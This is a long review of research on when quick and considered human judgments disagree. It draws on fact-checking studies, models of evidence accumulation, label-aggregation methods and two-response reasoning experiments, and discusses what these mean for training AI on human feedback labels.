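# Where quick and considered human judgments disagree: hard, counterintuitive and contested cases

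## Quick judgments, considered judgments and the ways they differ

A quick judgment is an answer given in seconds or a few minutes, without research or discussion. A considered judgment is an answer to the same question given with more time, information, discussion or expertise. The two usually match when the question is easy. People often expect mismatches to occur mostly in a small group of questions that are hard, counterintuitive or contested. Psychologists, doctors, fact-checkers and AI developers all have reason to check whether that is true.

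Political claims show the difference. In a 2012 interview, Mitt Romney said that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state's government, not just slowed its growth. Anyone can guess within seconds whether this is true, perhaps from a general opinion of Romney. To be confident, a reader would have to decide whether "government" means spending, staff or both, then find and compare the figures for the right years. The example comes from Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the web page of a research project on machine learning and human deliberation. The team estimates that one careful answer could take five hours of work.

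The cost of considered judgments matters for AI because many machine-learning systems learn from large numbers of examples labelled by people. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, the technical report of the same project, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) pointed out that quick judgments are often practically free, since websites record what people click on, like and share. But clicks and likes mostly reflect first impressions, and in their example, a student looking for lectures online would rather have the judgment of someone who had checked the lecturer's sources. The two kinds of judgment agree when a lecture is inaudible but differ when it is engaging and full of mistakes. In slides summarising the report, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), a presenter estimated that one careful label for a technical lecture would take two hours of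 expert work, or perhaps $100. The presenter also warned that a system which learns to win quick approval may do well by considered standards at first but will ultimately diverge from them.

Chatbots raise the same issue. Developers tune them partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which collects people's choices between possible answers and trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the usual forms of this feedback, in which a user presses thumbs up or down, or a paid annotator says which of two answers is better and by how much. Even these simple judgments are expensive in bulk, and Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gathered 4,200 such choices from 32 trained annotators, who could also answer "neutral". The annotators later watched replays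 of their own sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. These explanations took more effort to collect, but a choice alone doesn't show whether the annotator checked a fact or went by the tone of the answer.

It is unclear how much the newest models still depend on human choices; Lambert describes the balance between human and AI feedback as unknown. Where models do learn from human choices, the kind of mistake people make in quick judgments matters a good deal. Mistakes that vary from person to person tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but if most people make the same quick mistake on the same kind of question, more labels only reinforce it.

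### Four meanings of "considered"

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and takes little effort, and System 2, which is slower and takes more. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* traces this idea back at least to antiquity. Evans and colleagues instead sorted judgments by how long people took and whether they used outside information, because a person can apply analytical reasoning in a few seconds. Response time is easier to check than a mental process, but it doesn't show what people did with the extra time.

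The narrowest option is to give the same person more time. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had people judge headlines within seven seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, and then let them judge each headline again at leisure. On the second answer, belief in false headlines fell but belief in true ones did not. Because the person and the headline stay the same, this design comes close to isolating the effect of thought. But a person given only more time can draw only on what they already know.

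People can also look things up before judging. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, asked American crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, to rate how misleading 368 news articles were. One group was paid 50 cents to open each article and rate it. A second was paid a dollar to search for evidence and submit the best link before rating. A third, also paid a dollar, read links that the second group had found. Four journalists did their own research and rated the same articles. The correlation between one worker's ratings and one journalist's (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.46 when the worker saw no evidence beyond the article and 0.52 when the worker either searched for evidence or read the links.

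Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching online made judgments worse for a narrower set of articles, popular ones that professional fact-checkers had marked false or misleading. In each of four experiments, encouraging people to search raised the share who called such an article true by 6 to 7 percentage points. In a fifth experiment, which tracked what people found, the effect appeared mainly among those whose searches returned low-quality pages. Both findings can be true because Resnick and colleagues' correlation covers true and false articles together. Looking for more information is a kind of considered judgment, but its value depends on what the search returns.

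"Considered" can also mean that a group has talked the question over, as a jury does. Discussion differs from averaging, which requires no contact between people, and from simply sharing evidence. In Resnick and colleagues' experiment, workers who read other people's links agreed with one another more than those who searched alone, but in larger panels their average ratings tracked the journalists' less closely. The researchers suspect that reading the same links led the workers to make the same errors. People who discuss a question can also come to share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

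Many studies take an expert's answer as the considered judgment, which avoids the problem of how long or how well ordinary people think. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople with three professional fact-checkers on 207 articles. The laypeople saw only a headline and opening lines and took about 36 seconds per article, while the fact-checkers researched each article and could spend up to half an hour on it. Because the two groups were different people who also differed in time, information and training, we can't tell which of these differences caused a disagreement between them.

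The disagreement rate a study reports depends heavily on which judgments it compares. In Resnick and colleagues' study, one journalist's ratings correlated at only 0.65 with another's, so some of the mismatch between a layperson and a journalist would remain if a second journalist took the layperson's place. Asking the same person twice removes differences between people but biases the result toward agreement, because people tend to stand by what they have already said. Bago and colleagues saw signs of this with headlines that clashed with participants' politics. People who had already given a hurried answer were less accurate in their final answer than people who answered only once, without a time limit.

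### Corrected, introduced and shared errors

Many questions have a reference answer, which a study treats as correct based on proof, measurement or an expert decision. For these questions, each pair of quick and considered answers falls into one of four cells, depending on whether each one matches the reference answer.

| | Considered answer right | Considered answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick answer right** | Both right | Introduced error |
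| **Quick answer wrong** | Corrected error | Shared error |

A corrected error is a mistake in a quick judgment that careful thought fixes, as people hope it will. An introduced error occurs when someone starts with the right answer but abandons it after more reasoning or searching. A shared error is present in both the quick and the considered judgment.

On a yes-or-no question, the agreement rate is the sum of the "both right" and "shared error" cells, so it counts every shared error as a success. In an invented example, 100 questions produce 80 pairs of answers that are both right, 8 corrected errors, 2 introduced errors and 10 shared errors. Agreement is 90 percent, and quick answers are right 82 times. If only 50 pairs were both right and 40 were shared errors, agreement would still be 90 percent, but quick answers would be right only 52 times. The rate also doesn't show whether careful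 thought helps or harms. With 2 corrected errors and 8 introduced errors, agreement would be the same, but careful thought would introduce more errors than it corrected.

*Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019) compares people's initial answers with the ones they settled on after more time. It covers 27,830 people who took a licensing examination for doctors in the United States. In a one-hour block of 40 to 45 multiple-choice questions, the average examinee went back to 16 and changed the answer on 1.4 of them, about 3 percent of the block. Per examinee, an average of 0.59 changes went from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong. Examinees therefore corrected about three errors for every two they introduced, a modest gain.

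Another 0.38 changes per examinee went from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. When a question has several wrong options, two wrong answers agree only if they are the same. Examinees also left an average of 14.6 revisited answers unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues did not split these into right and wrong, so the figure includes any mistakes that examinees reviewed and kept. The data come from an examination, where people choose which questions to revisit and seldom give a hasty first answer. Results could be quite different for randomly chosen questions under a stricter time limit.

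Reconsidering a judgment can also introduce more errors than it corrects. In the second experiment by Aslett and colleagues, people judged a false article, searched online and judged it again. Of those who had first rated it correctly, 17.6 percent switched to calling it true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had first believed it switched to calling it false.

None of these labels applies where there is no reference answer. A case is genuinely contested when informed people still differ after careful thought and nothing settles the matter. The three fact-checkers whom Allen and colleagues hired gave the same verdict on 49 percent of the articles, split two to one on 42 percent and gave three different verdicts on the rest. In a trial round, the researchers had them discuss their larger differences and found "real, reasoned disagreements" rather than sloppiness. For example, an article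 can mislead by asking a loaded question without stating anything false, and the verdict depends on what the reader thinks "misleading" covers. If someone changes their mind about such an article, a researcher can record the change but has no grounds for calling it a correction or an error. A split vote does not prove that a case is genuinely contested, though, because one of the three fact-checkers may have missed a document.

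### Easy, hard, counterintuitive and contested items

An item is one question, image, case or pair of answers that someone judges. Its type depends on who is judging. For example, a chest X-ray may be easy for a radiologist to judge but impossible for everyone else.

On an easy item, nearly all quick answers are right. Educated adults know at once what half of $100 is. On a hard item, quick answers are close to guesses. Most people would have to guess whether the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep at its deepest point, an example from Allen and colleagues. On a counterintuitive item, most quick answers are wrong in the same direction. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that springs to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On a contested item, there is real disagreement about the answer, such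 as whether a news story made up of accurate but one-sided statements is misleading.

Evans and colleagues defined the first three types numerically. Users of their web app, ThinkAgain, estimated the probability that a claim was true, and the researchers squared the difference between that estimate and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question, so the researchers treated questions with an average error near 0 as easy, near 0.25 as difficult and above 0.25 as counterintuitive. But this measure can classify a question as counterintuitive even when most people answer it correctly. If 70 percent of people are certain and right and 30 percent are certain and wrong, the average error is 0.30. The share of quick answers that are wrong is a safer guide to whether a question is counterintuitive.

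### The clustering claim

The clustering claim is that, for a specified group of people, limit on quick answers and meaning of "considered", quick and considered answers disagree at a markedly higher rate on hard, counterintuitive and contested items than on easy ones. Because the claim is about rates, it can hold even if most disagreements fall on easy items. For example, if 90 of 100 items are easy and 5 percent of those produce a disagreement, they account for 4.5 disagreements, while the ten harder items, at 30 percent, account for only 3.

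Part of the claim is close to arithmetic. If 98 percent of quick answers and 98 percent of considered answers to a yes-or-no item are right, the two can disagree for at most 4 percent of people. The other types of item have no such simple limit. Evans and colleagues expected a person's fast and slow answers to be very similar on questions that are either very easy or very difficult for that person, presumably because someone who has no way of working out the answer is still guessing at the end. Disagreement should then be highest on items that people can't solve in thirty seconds but can in ten minutes, and lower on harder ones. Most quick answers to counterintuitive items are wrong by definition, but considered answers differ from them only if further thought changes people's minds. If it doesn't, the quick and considered answers share the same errors, and the item looks the same as an easy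 one in the agreement figures.

Two people will often disagree about a contested item however long they think, so a mismatch between one person's quick answer and another's considered answer may have nothing to do with speed. Studies of contested items therefore need to measure how much considered answers differ from each other, as a baseline, and show that quick answers differ from considered ones by more than that.

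The claim would be wrong if disagreement were about equally common on every type of item, which would happen if most of it came from slips of attention. It would also be wrong if disagreement were low on hard and counterintuitive items because people kept their first answers, or if considered answers often went wrong on easy items, as could happen when a search turns up bad pages. A fair test has to sort the items with one set of answers and measure disagreement with another. Otherwise, the chance errors that make an item look hard would also count as disagreements.

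Allen and colleagues' data allow a rough test of the claim. They used the average rating of 26 laypeople as the quick judgment, sorted articles into true and not true by that rating, and compared the result with the fact-checkers' most common verdict. The two disagreed on 17 percent of articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 26 percent where they were not. The claim predicts a difference in this direction, but the gap is not large. Expert unanimity is also a poor measure of how easy an article is for laypeople to judge, and some of the 17 percent may well be counterintuitive articles that the fact-checkers agreed on and the crowd got wrong.

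## What models of judgment predict about where answers change

Mathematical models of judgment make the clustering claim more precise. For an item of a given difficulty, they predict the chance that a quick answer is right, the chance that a later answer is right, and how often the two differ. Psychologists developed many of these models for simple visual tasks, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right.

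### Evidence that builds up over time

In the dot task, only some of the dots move together and the rest move at random, so a single glance is unreliable and people do better by combining many. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes the standard account of how they do this, the drift diffusion model. In the model, a running tally of the evidence starts at zero, favouring neither answer. At every moment, the tally moves a small, steady amount towards the right answer and a random amount in either direction. The steady movement per unit of time is the drift rate, v, and the size of the random movements is the noise, s. When time runs out, the person gives whichever answer the tally favours.

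By time t, drift has moved the tally a distance of vt. The random movements partly cancel out, so the tally's standard deviation is only s√t. The answer is right with probability Φ(v√t/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A high drift rate v means the item is easy for that person, while a rate of zero means they are guessing, however long they look.

Suppose the noise is 1, the quick answer comes at time 1 and the considered answer comes at time 9. The quick answer is then right with probability Φ(v) and the considered answer with probability Φ(3v). The table gives the results in percent, using the types of error defined earlier.

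| Drift rate | Quick answer right | Considered answer right | Corrected errors | Introduced errors | Shared errors | All changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 30.4 | 39.2 |
| 0.52 | 69.8 | 94.1 | 26.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 15.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Extra time doesn't improve accuracy on the hardest items, and it adds about 2 points on the easiest, where there are few errors left to correct. The gain is largest, about 24 points, near a drift rate of 0.52.

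Changed answers are most common at a drift rate of zero, where 39 percent of people end up with a different answer. The considered tally there is the quick tally plus eight more units of noise, so the two have a correlation of √(1/9), or 1/3. Two such tallies fall on opposite sides of zero with probability arccos(1/3)/π, or 0.39. Half of the changes correct an error and half introduce one, so thinking longer does not improve accuracy on these items. A researcher who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that thinking matters most there.

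This seems to contradict Evans and colleagues, who expected fast and slow answers to be very similar on the most difficult questions. But their users gave probabilities, so someone with no idea could say 50 percent both times, while a yes-or-no question would make that person guess twice, and the guesses may differ. The share of answers that change also depends on how much longer the considered judgment takes. At a drift rate of zero, doubling the time changes 25 percent of answers, and increasing it by a tenth changes about 10 percent.

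Outside such experiments, people usually decide for themselves when to stop. Bogacz and colleagues represent this with a threshold, so that the person answers once the tally is far enough from zero. A higher threshold makes answers slower and more accurate. With noise and threshold both at 1, the average decision takes 1 unit of time at a drift rate of zero and about 0.48 at a drift rate of 2, so people spend longer on harder items without being told to. When drift rates vary, wrong answers tend to be slower than right ones, because most errors occur on the hard items. Slow answers in a dataset can therefore be less accurate than fast ones even if more time would have improved both.

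### Changes of mind in the laboratory

Experimenters can observe changes of mind by having people steer a handle or a mouse cursor towards their answer, because people sometimes start towards one answer and then turn to the other. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, four people judged moving dots in this way. They changed their minds most often when the motion was weak, and the changes tended to improve accuracy. *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* describes a similar experiment in which people also changed their minds about displays that had no common motion and therefore no right answer.

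*A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* reports that people were more likely to fix an error when the motion was strong, but they also made fewer errors. In the worked example, extra time also corrects a larger share of quick errors as the drift rate rises, from 39 percent at zero to 89 percent at 0.52 and nearly 100 percent at 2, while quick errors become rare.

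The model also predicts fairly well how often people change their answers. In *An initial ‘snapshot’ of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed of subsequent changes of mind*, people were right on 67 percent of their first responses to a visual task and 80 percent of their final ones. They corrected an error on 18.5 percent of trials and introduced one on 5.4 percent. With a single drift rate that fits both accuracy figures, the model would predict changes on about 28 percent of trials, slightly more than the 24 percent observed. People may change their answers less often than predicted because they are reluctant to abandon one they have already given.

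These changes happen within about a second, and in most of the experiments people may still have been receiving evidence when they began to move. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, participants were told to respond only after the display had ended, and they still reversed 3 percent of their choices. So people can change their minds without seeing anything new, as they must when a study gives them only more time. But judging dots is very different from checking a politician's record, where evidence comes in separate pieces and one document may settle the matter.

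### Items that mislead at first

If the drift always points towards the right answer, quick answers can't be right less than half the time, so the model can't represent counterintuitive items. To represent the bat-and-ball puzzle, the tally has to drift towards the wrong answer at first. At a drift rate of −0.52, quick answers, given at time 1, are right only 30 percent of the time. If the drift reverses just after the quick answer and stays at +0.52, 89 percent of considered answers are right at time 9. If it reverses only at time 5, the figure is 43 percent. Thinking longer lowers accuracy until the drift reverses, so in this second case someone who answers at time 5 has a 12 percent chance of being right, compared with 30 percent at time 1.

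If the drift never reverses, accuracy falls to 6 percent by time 9. People change their answers as often as they do at +0.52, but about nine in ten of the changes now introduce an error. With a stronger negative drift, such as −2, only 2 percent change their answers, the same as for an easy item with a drift rate of +2, but nearly everyone else is wrong both times.

For contested items, the drift must point in different directions for different people. If half of a group has a drift rate of +1 and the other half −1, the group splits evenly, just as it would on an item that leaves everyone guessing. But only 16 percent of the group change their answers between times 1 and 9, compared with 39 percent of the guessers. Asking the same people again can therefore help distinguish a contested item from a hard one when a single round of votes can't.

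### One process or two

The drift model doesn't explain why early evidence would favour the wrong answer. Dual-process accounts explain this by proposing that intuition (System 1) supplies the tempting answer, which deliberation (System 2) may overrule. *Errors, Fast and Slow* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2024) turns this idea into a model in which either process may determine the answer on a given trial. The intuitive process is faster and more consistent, while the deliberative one usually favours the right answer. In the Stroop task, for example, people name a word's ink colour. Reading the word is more automatic than naming the colour, so the processes conflict when the word "blue" appears in red ink and agree when the word is "red".

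Suppose that intuition and deliberation each produce half of the answers. Intuition takes one second and gives its favoured answer 90 percent of the time. Deliberation takes three seconds and is right 80 percent of the time. When intuition favours the wrong answer, 45 percent of answers are right. Errors then take 1.4 seconds on average and right answers 2.8, because most errors come from intuition. When intuition favours the right answer, 85 percent of answers are right. Errors then take 2.3 seconds on average and right answers 1.9, because intuition is seldom wrong and most errors come from deliberation.

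A drift model can also produce fast or slow errors, but researchers generally have to adjust it after seeing the data. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's model specifies the pattern in advance, so data could refute it. They tested four predictions on each of 31 datasets collected by other researchers. Conflict should make errors more common, correct answers slower, and errors faster than correct answers, while alignment should make errors slower than correct answers. Of the 124 tests, 104 supported the predictions at the 1 percent significance level, and nine were not significant even at the 10 percent level.

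That is strong support, though it depends on which response the researchers counted as intuitive. The intuitive response is obvious in the Stroop task. In a task where people repeatedly chose between rewards, the researchers assumed it was to stay with an option that had just given a reward and leave one that hadn't. Errors under conflict were not reliably faster in that task, which could mean that the model is wrong or that the researchers picked the wrong intuition.

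Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, present evidence for a single process. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, each time seeing four experts' forecasts and how often each expert had been right before. Forst and Glöckner told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds per choice and picked the statistically better stock 87 percent of the time. The reflective group took 9.2 seconds and picked it 91 percent of the time.

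Forst and Glöckner propose that the single process is a network in which the forecasts and the two stocks strengthen or weaken one another until the network settles on one stock. The longer it takes to settle, the slower the predicted choice. They compared the network with step-by-step rules, such as following the best expert or adding up the forecasts weighted by each expert's record. The network best matched the choices, decision times and confidence of 59 percent of participants. The mix of strategies didn't differ significantly between the groups, whereas more of the reflective group should have used step-by-step rules if deliberating meant switching to them. People also chose faster when the forecasts agreed. This is hard to explain if they were adding up the forecasts one at a time, because the number of forecasts never varied.

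The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized difference in strategies but could easily have missed a small one. The task also showed all the evidence on the screen at once and had no tempting wrong answer like the one in the bat-and-ball puzzle, so it was unlikely to produce a conflict between intuition and reasoning. Forst and Glöckner caution that people may use different processes in other tasks. Their comparison also didn't include an evidence accumulation model, which might also explain why slower answers were better.

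The two studies are compatible because one process may be enough for weighing visible evidence even if puzzles with a tempting wrong answer involve two. Researchers also disagree about what intuition can do. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys finds no solid basis for the common assumption that some kinds of answer are beyond fast intuition. If he is right, many people who end up with the right answer to a counterintuitive item had it from the start, and fewer than usually assumed got there by correcting a wrong first answer. Researchers can check this by having the same person answer twice.

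### Several people judging the same item

Developers who buy cheap labels often collect several for each item and take the majority. If each of five people is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)². This is 84 percent when p is 70 percent, 50 percent when p is 50 percent, and 16 percent when p is 30 percent, as it could be on a counterintuitive item.

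Voting also discards information about how strong each person's evidence was. At a drift rate of 0.52, five quick answers take five units of time in total, and their majority is right 84 percent of the time. One person who worked for five units would be right 88 percent of the time. On an item whose drift starts at −0.52 and reverses after the quick answer, the quick majority is right about 16 percent of the time, while one considered answer at time 9 is right 89 percent of the time.

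Some methods give more weight to better labellers. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD that uses only the labels to estimate each labeller's ability (α), each image's easiness (β) and the correct labels. The probability that a label is right is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A labeller with an ability of 1 is right 88 percent of the time on an image with an easiness of 2, but only 55 percent of the time on an image with an easiness of 0.2. Tripling the labeller's ability raises accuracy on the harder image to only 65 percent.

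In one simulation with hard and easy images, GLAD got 4.5 percent of the labels wrong, compared with 11.2 percent for majority voting and 8.4 percent for a method that allowed for the labelers' ability but not the images' difficulty. Whitehill and colleagues also had online workers judge whether 160 photographs showed a smile of real enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78 percent of the photographs, and majority voting matched them on 72 percent.

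Each photograph had about 22 labels. If workers had been right 70 percent of the time on every photograph, with independent errors, a majority vote of 21 workers would have been right about 97 percent of the time. The much lower figure suggests that on some photographs most workers made the same mistake or were close to guessing. GLAD can represent guessing, and it allows for labellers who reliably give the opposite of the right answer, but it can't represent an image that misleads competent people. Easiness is always positive in the model, so a labeller with positive ability always has at least an even chance of being right. On a misleading image, GLAD will tend to infer the majority's wrong answer and lower its ability estimates for the people who were right.

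*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) uses a simpler model with two kinds of item. All annotators agree on easy items, and on hard ones each flips a coin. In the paper's example, two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900. With fair coins, they would agree on about half of the hard items by chance, so the 100 disagreements suggest about 100 more hard items among the agreements. At 95 percent confidence, up to 13.8 percent of the agreed labels could be coin flips. Yet Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement corrected for chance, would be 0.8, which researchers usually regard as good.

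More annotators expose more of these lucky agreements, since five fair coins all land the same way only one time in 16. But this assumes that annotators are equally likely to choose either label on a hard item. If two annotators each choose the same tempting but wrong label on 90 percent of the hard items, they will agree on 82 percent of them. Their agreement then hides most of the hard items, and adding annotators with the same inclination won't help much.

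Coin-flip labels on hard items can also cause errors on easy ones. *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) contrasts these labels with slips of attention, which fall on items at random and which common learning algorithms tolerate well. Hard items tend to resemble one another, so arbitrary labels on them can shift the line an algorithm draws between categories and make it misclassify easy items nearby. For the voted perceptron, an algorithm then popular in language processing, the analysis indicates that the damage can persist however large the dataset grows. The analysis assumes an unfavourable case and simplifies how the algorithm learns, so it shows a risk but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

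### Results that would count against the models

If the drift rate is constant, accuracy at one time determines accuracy at every other time. If 60 percent of people are right at time 1, 69 percent should be right at time 4 and 78 percent at time 9. If people are guessing on an item at time 1, accuracy should stay at 50 percent. If it jumps to 95 percent, evidence must have arrived late, as when someone works out the trick in a puzzle or finds the right document. If such jumps were common, considered judgment would improve accuracy most on the hardest items, not the moderately hard ones.

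The coin-flip model can be tested just as directly. In the example with 900 agreements, about 100 happened by chance, so a third annotator should disagree with about 50 of them. Far fewer disagreements would mean either that hidden hard items are rarer than the model implies or that all three annotators tend toward the same answer. Only checking the agreed labels against a reference answer would show which.

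## When the same person answers twice

Psychologists use the two-response design, which Bago and colleagues used for headlines, to learn whether people who solve a counterintuitive problem had the right answer from the start. People first answer quickly, against a deadline and while remembering a pattern of dots, and then give a considered answer with no time limit. The deadline leaves little time for reasoning, and the dots occupy the working memory that reasoning needs.

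To find out whether people fail a problem because it misleads them or because they can't do the arithmetic, researchers also pair each misleading problem with a control version that has almost the same wording but no trap. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. In the control version, the bat costs $1, so the same quick subtraction gives the right answer. Someone who solves the control but not the original can evidently read and subtract, so their mistake must come from the words "more than".

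### Misleading problems and their controls

*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four online experiments with 419 people in total. Half of the problems concerned base rates, meaning how common each group is. For example, a study contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person drawn at random from it is strong. The description suggests a boxer, but there are 199 engineers for every boxer, so "boxer" is the better answer only if strength is more than 199 times as common among boxers. The control version swaps the two numbers, so that the description and the base rate both point to a boxer.

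The other problems were syllogisms, in which people say whether a conclusion follows from two premises. The conclusion "roses are flowers" doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water", but many people accept it because they know it is true. The control version swaps the conclusion with the second premise, which makes the argument valid. If all flowers need water and roses are flowers, then roses need water.

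One experiment told people to answer immediately. Another added a deadline of three seconds, about the time a separate group needed to read a problem and click on an answer. The other two used the dot task, one without the deadline and one with it. The four experiments had similar results, so the table pools them. It shows percentages of trials, where a trial is one person's pair of answers to one problem.

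| Problem | Right twice | Wrong twice | Corrected errors | Introduced errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, misleading | 30 | 57 | 10 | 3 |
| Base rate, control | 90 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Syllogism, misleading | 42 | 48 | 6 | 4 |
| Syllogism, control | 73 | 18 | 5 | 4 |

On base-rate problems, people changed their answers in about 13 percent of misleading trials and 6 percent of controls, so disagreements between quick and considered answers clustered on the counterintuitive items, as the clustering claim predicts. But final accuracy differed far more, at 40 percent on the misleading problems and 94 percent on the controls. Someone who looked only at agreement, which was 87 percent on the misleading problems and 94 percent on the controls, might well decide that quick answers were nearly as good on one as on the other. On syllogisms, people changed their answers about equally often, 9.6 percent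 of the time on misleading problems and 9.1 percent on controls, although final accuracy was 48 percent on the former and 77 percent on the latter.

Agreement stayed high because extra time alone rarely changed an answer. On misleading base-rate problems, 67 percent of quick answers and 60 percent of considered answers were wrong. Both answers were wrong on 57 percent of trials, so about 95 percent of the final errors had been there from the start. The accuracy figures alone don't show this, since they are consistent with an overlap of anywhere from 27 to 60 percent of trials.

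People were much better at correcting mistakes on the control versions, which had no misleading cue. When they first got a base-rate control wrong, they corrected it 55 percent of the time, presumably because many of these mistakes were slips. They corrected only 15 percent of their first errors on the misleading versions.

The results also suggest that intuition can produce correct answers to misleading problems. Among correct final answers to these problems, 75 percent on base rates and 88 percent on syllogisms had been correct the first time. Neither the deadline nor the dot task reduced the share of trials in which both answers were correct, so slow reasoning during the first few seconds is unlikely to explain the correct first answers.

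Luck is harder to rule out, because each problem had only two possible answers. About 8 percent of quick answers to the base-rate controls were wrong. If all of these were unlucky guesses, there should have been about as many lucky ones. Guessing at the same rate on the misleading versions would account for 8 of the 33 percentage points of correct quick answers, so luck would not explain most of them. On the syllogisms, however, the same calculation shows that luck could explain up to 23 of the 46 points, or half of the correct quick answers.

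Guessing would also help explain why people changed their answers to both kinds of syllogism about equally often. On the control syllogisms, they corrected 72 errors and introduced 64, close to the even split that the drift model predicts for people who are guessing. Bago and De Neys argue against guessing partly because individuals were consistent. About 60 percent of participants showed the same pattern, such as two wrong answers, on every misleading base-rate problem they answered. Only 35 percent did so on the syllogisms, so the argument is much weaker there.

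People who changed their answers tended to have doubts from the start. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence in a first answer was about 15 points lower when the person later changed it, so low confidence might serve as a warning sign. People took longer over final answers that differed from their first ones, and were still 15 to 20 points less confident in them than in answers they had kept.

### Fifty versions of the same problem

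People might do better if they saw the same kind of misleading problem repeatedly. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in an hour, mixed with 50 controls. In one version, a building's residents have 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats, and the question is how many cats there are. The tempting answer is 40, but the right one is 20. Participants answered each problem twice, choosing from four options, first within five seconds while remembering a pattern and then without restrictions. Nobody told them whether they were right.

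Thirty-eight of the 62 were wrong both times on most of the problems throughout the hour. The participants as a whole got 99 percent of their final answers to the controls right, and nearly all the errors on the misleading versions were the tempting answer, so these 38 weren't clicking at random. Another ten started out wrong but worked out the solution before the twentieth problem. The remaining 14 gave the right final answer to the first problem and mostly kept answering correctly. These figures may overstate how well people do if they have never seen the puzzle, since 17 participants said afterwards that they had seen the original and could give its answer.

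After correcting one or two errors, the people who found the solution usually gave the right answer within the deadline, even though the objects and numbers changed from problem to problem. Their quick and considered answers therefore disagreed only briefly, because both were wrong before the insight and right afterwards. If the same people label thousands of similar items, their quick and considered answers may rarely disagree, whether or not they have understood the task.

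Nine of the 14 people who solved the first problem had given a wrong answer under the deadline and then corrected it, and the ten who learned later usually had their insight while thinking about a final answer. Over the whole session, though, nearly all of these people's correct answers were already correct under the deadline. Experiments that use several problems of one type may therefore overstate how often people's intuitions are right from the start, because some quick successes depend on an earlier problem the person had to think through.

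The 38 who stayed wrong may still have been capable of solving the problem. Raoelison and De Neys cite earlier work in which people did better after learning about the underlying equation. These participants had time to think but were given no such explanation.

### Trivia questions and news headlines

In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) used trivia questions with a false detail rather than logic puzzles. One example is how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. In each of two experiments, 100 people answered ten of these distorted questions and ten ordinary ones, all multiple choice. The correct choice for a distorted question was that it couldn't be answered in that form. Participants got about nine in ten of the ordinary questions right, so ignorance explains few of the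 errors on the distorted ones.

In the first experiment, which had a five-second deadline, people answered 19 percent of the distorted questions correctly both times and 63 percent incorrectly both times. They corrected an error on 17 percent and introduced one on 1 percent. On ordinary questions, their answers changed between right and wrong only 7 percent of the time. Here again, changes were more common on the distorted questions, and people made most of their errors both times.

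When people thought again, they corrected about 14 errors for each one they introduced, compared with about three on the misleading base-rate problems. A likely reason is that someone who notices the name Moses has found a plain factual mistake and has no reason to go back to "two". In a base-rate problem, the description still points to the wrong answer even after the person has understood the numbers.

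The second experiment shortened the deadline to four seconds and gave people a harder pattern to remember. Quick answers to distorted questions fell from 20 to 13 percent correct, but final accuracy hardly changed, from 36 to 34 percent, so corrected errors rose to about 23 percent of trials. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on how much the experimenter rushes people, even if their considered answers are no better. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because Beucler and colleagues discarded 32 percent of trials in the second experiment and 18 percent in the first, mainly for missed deadlines or forgotten patterns.

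Judgments about news headlines are closer to those that websites and AI developers collect. The statistical model in Bago and colleagues' headline study implies that reflection cut the odds of accepting a false political headline by about a third and barely changed the odds for a true one.

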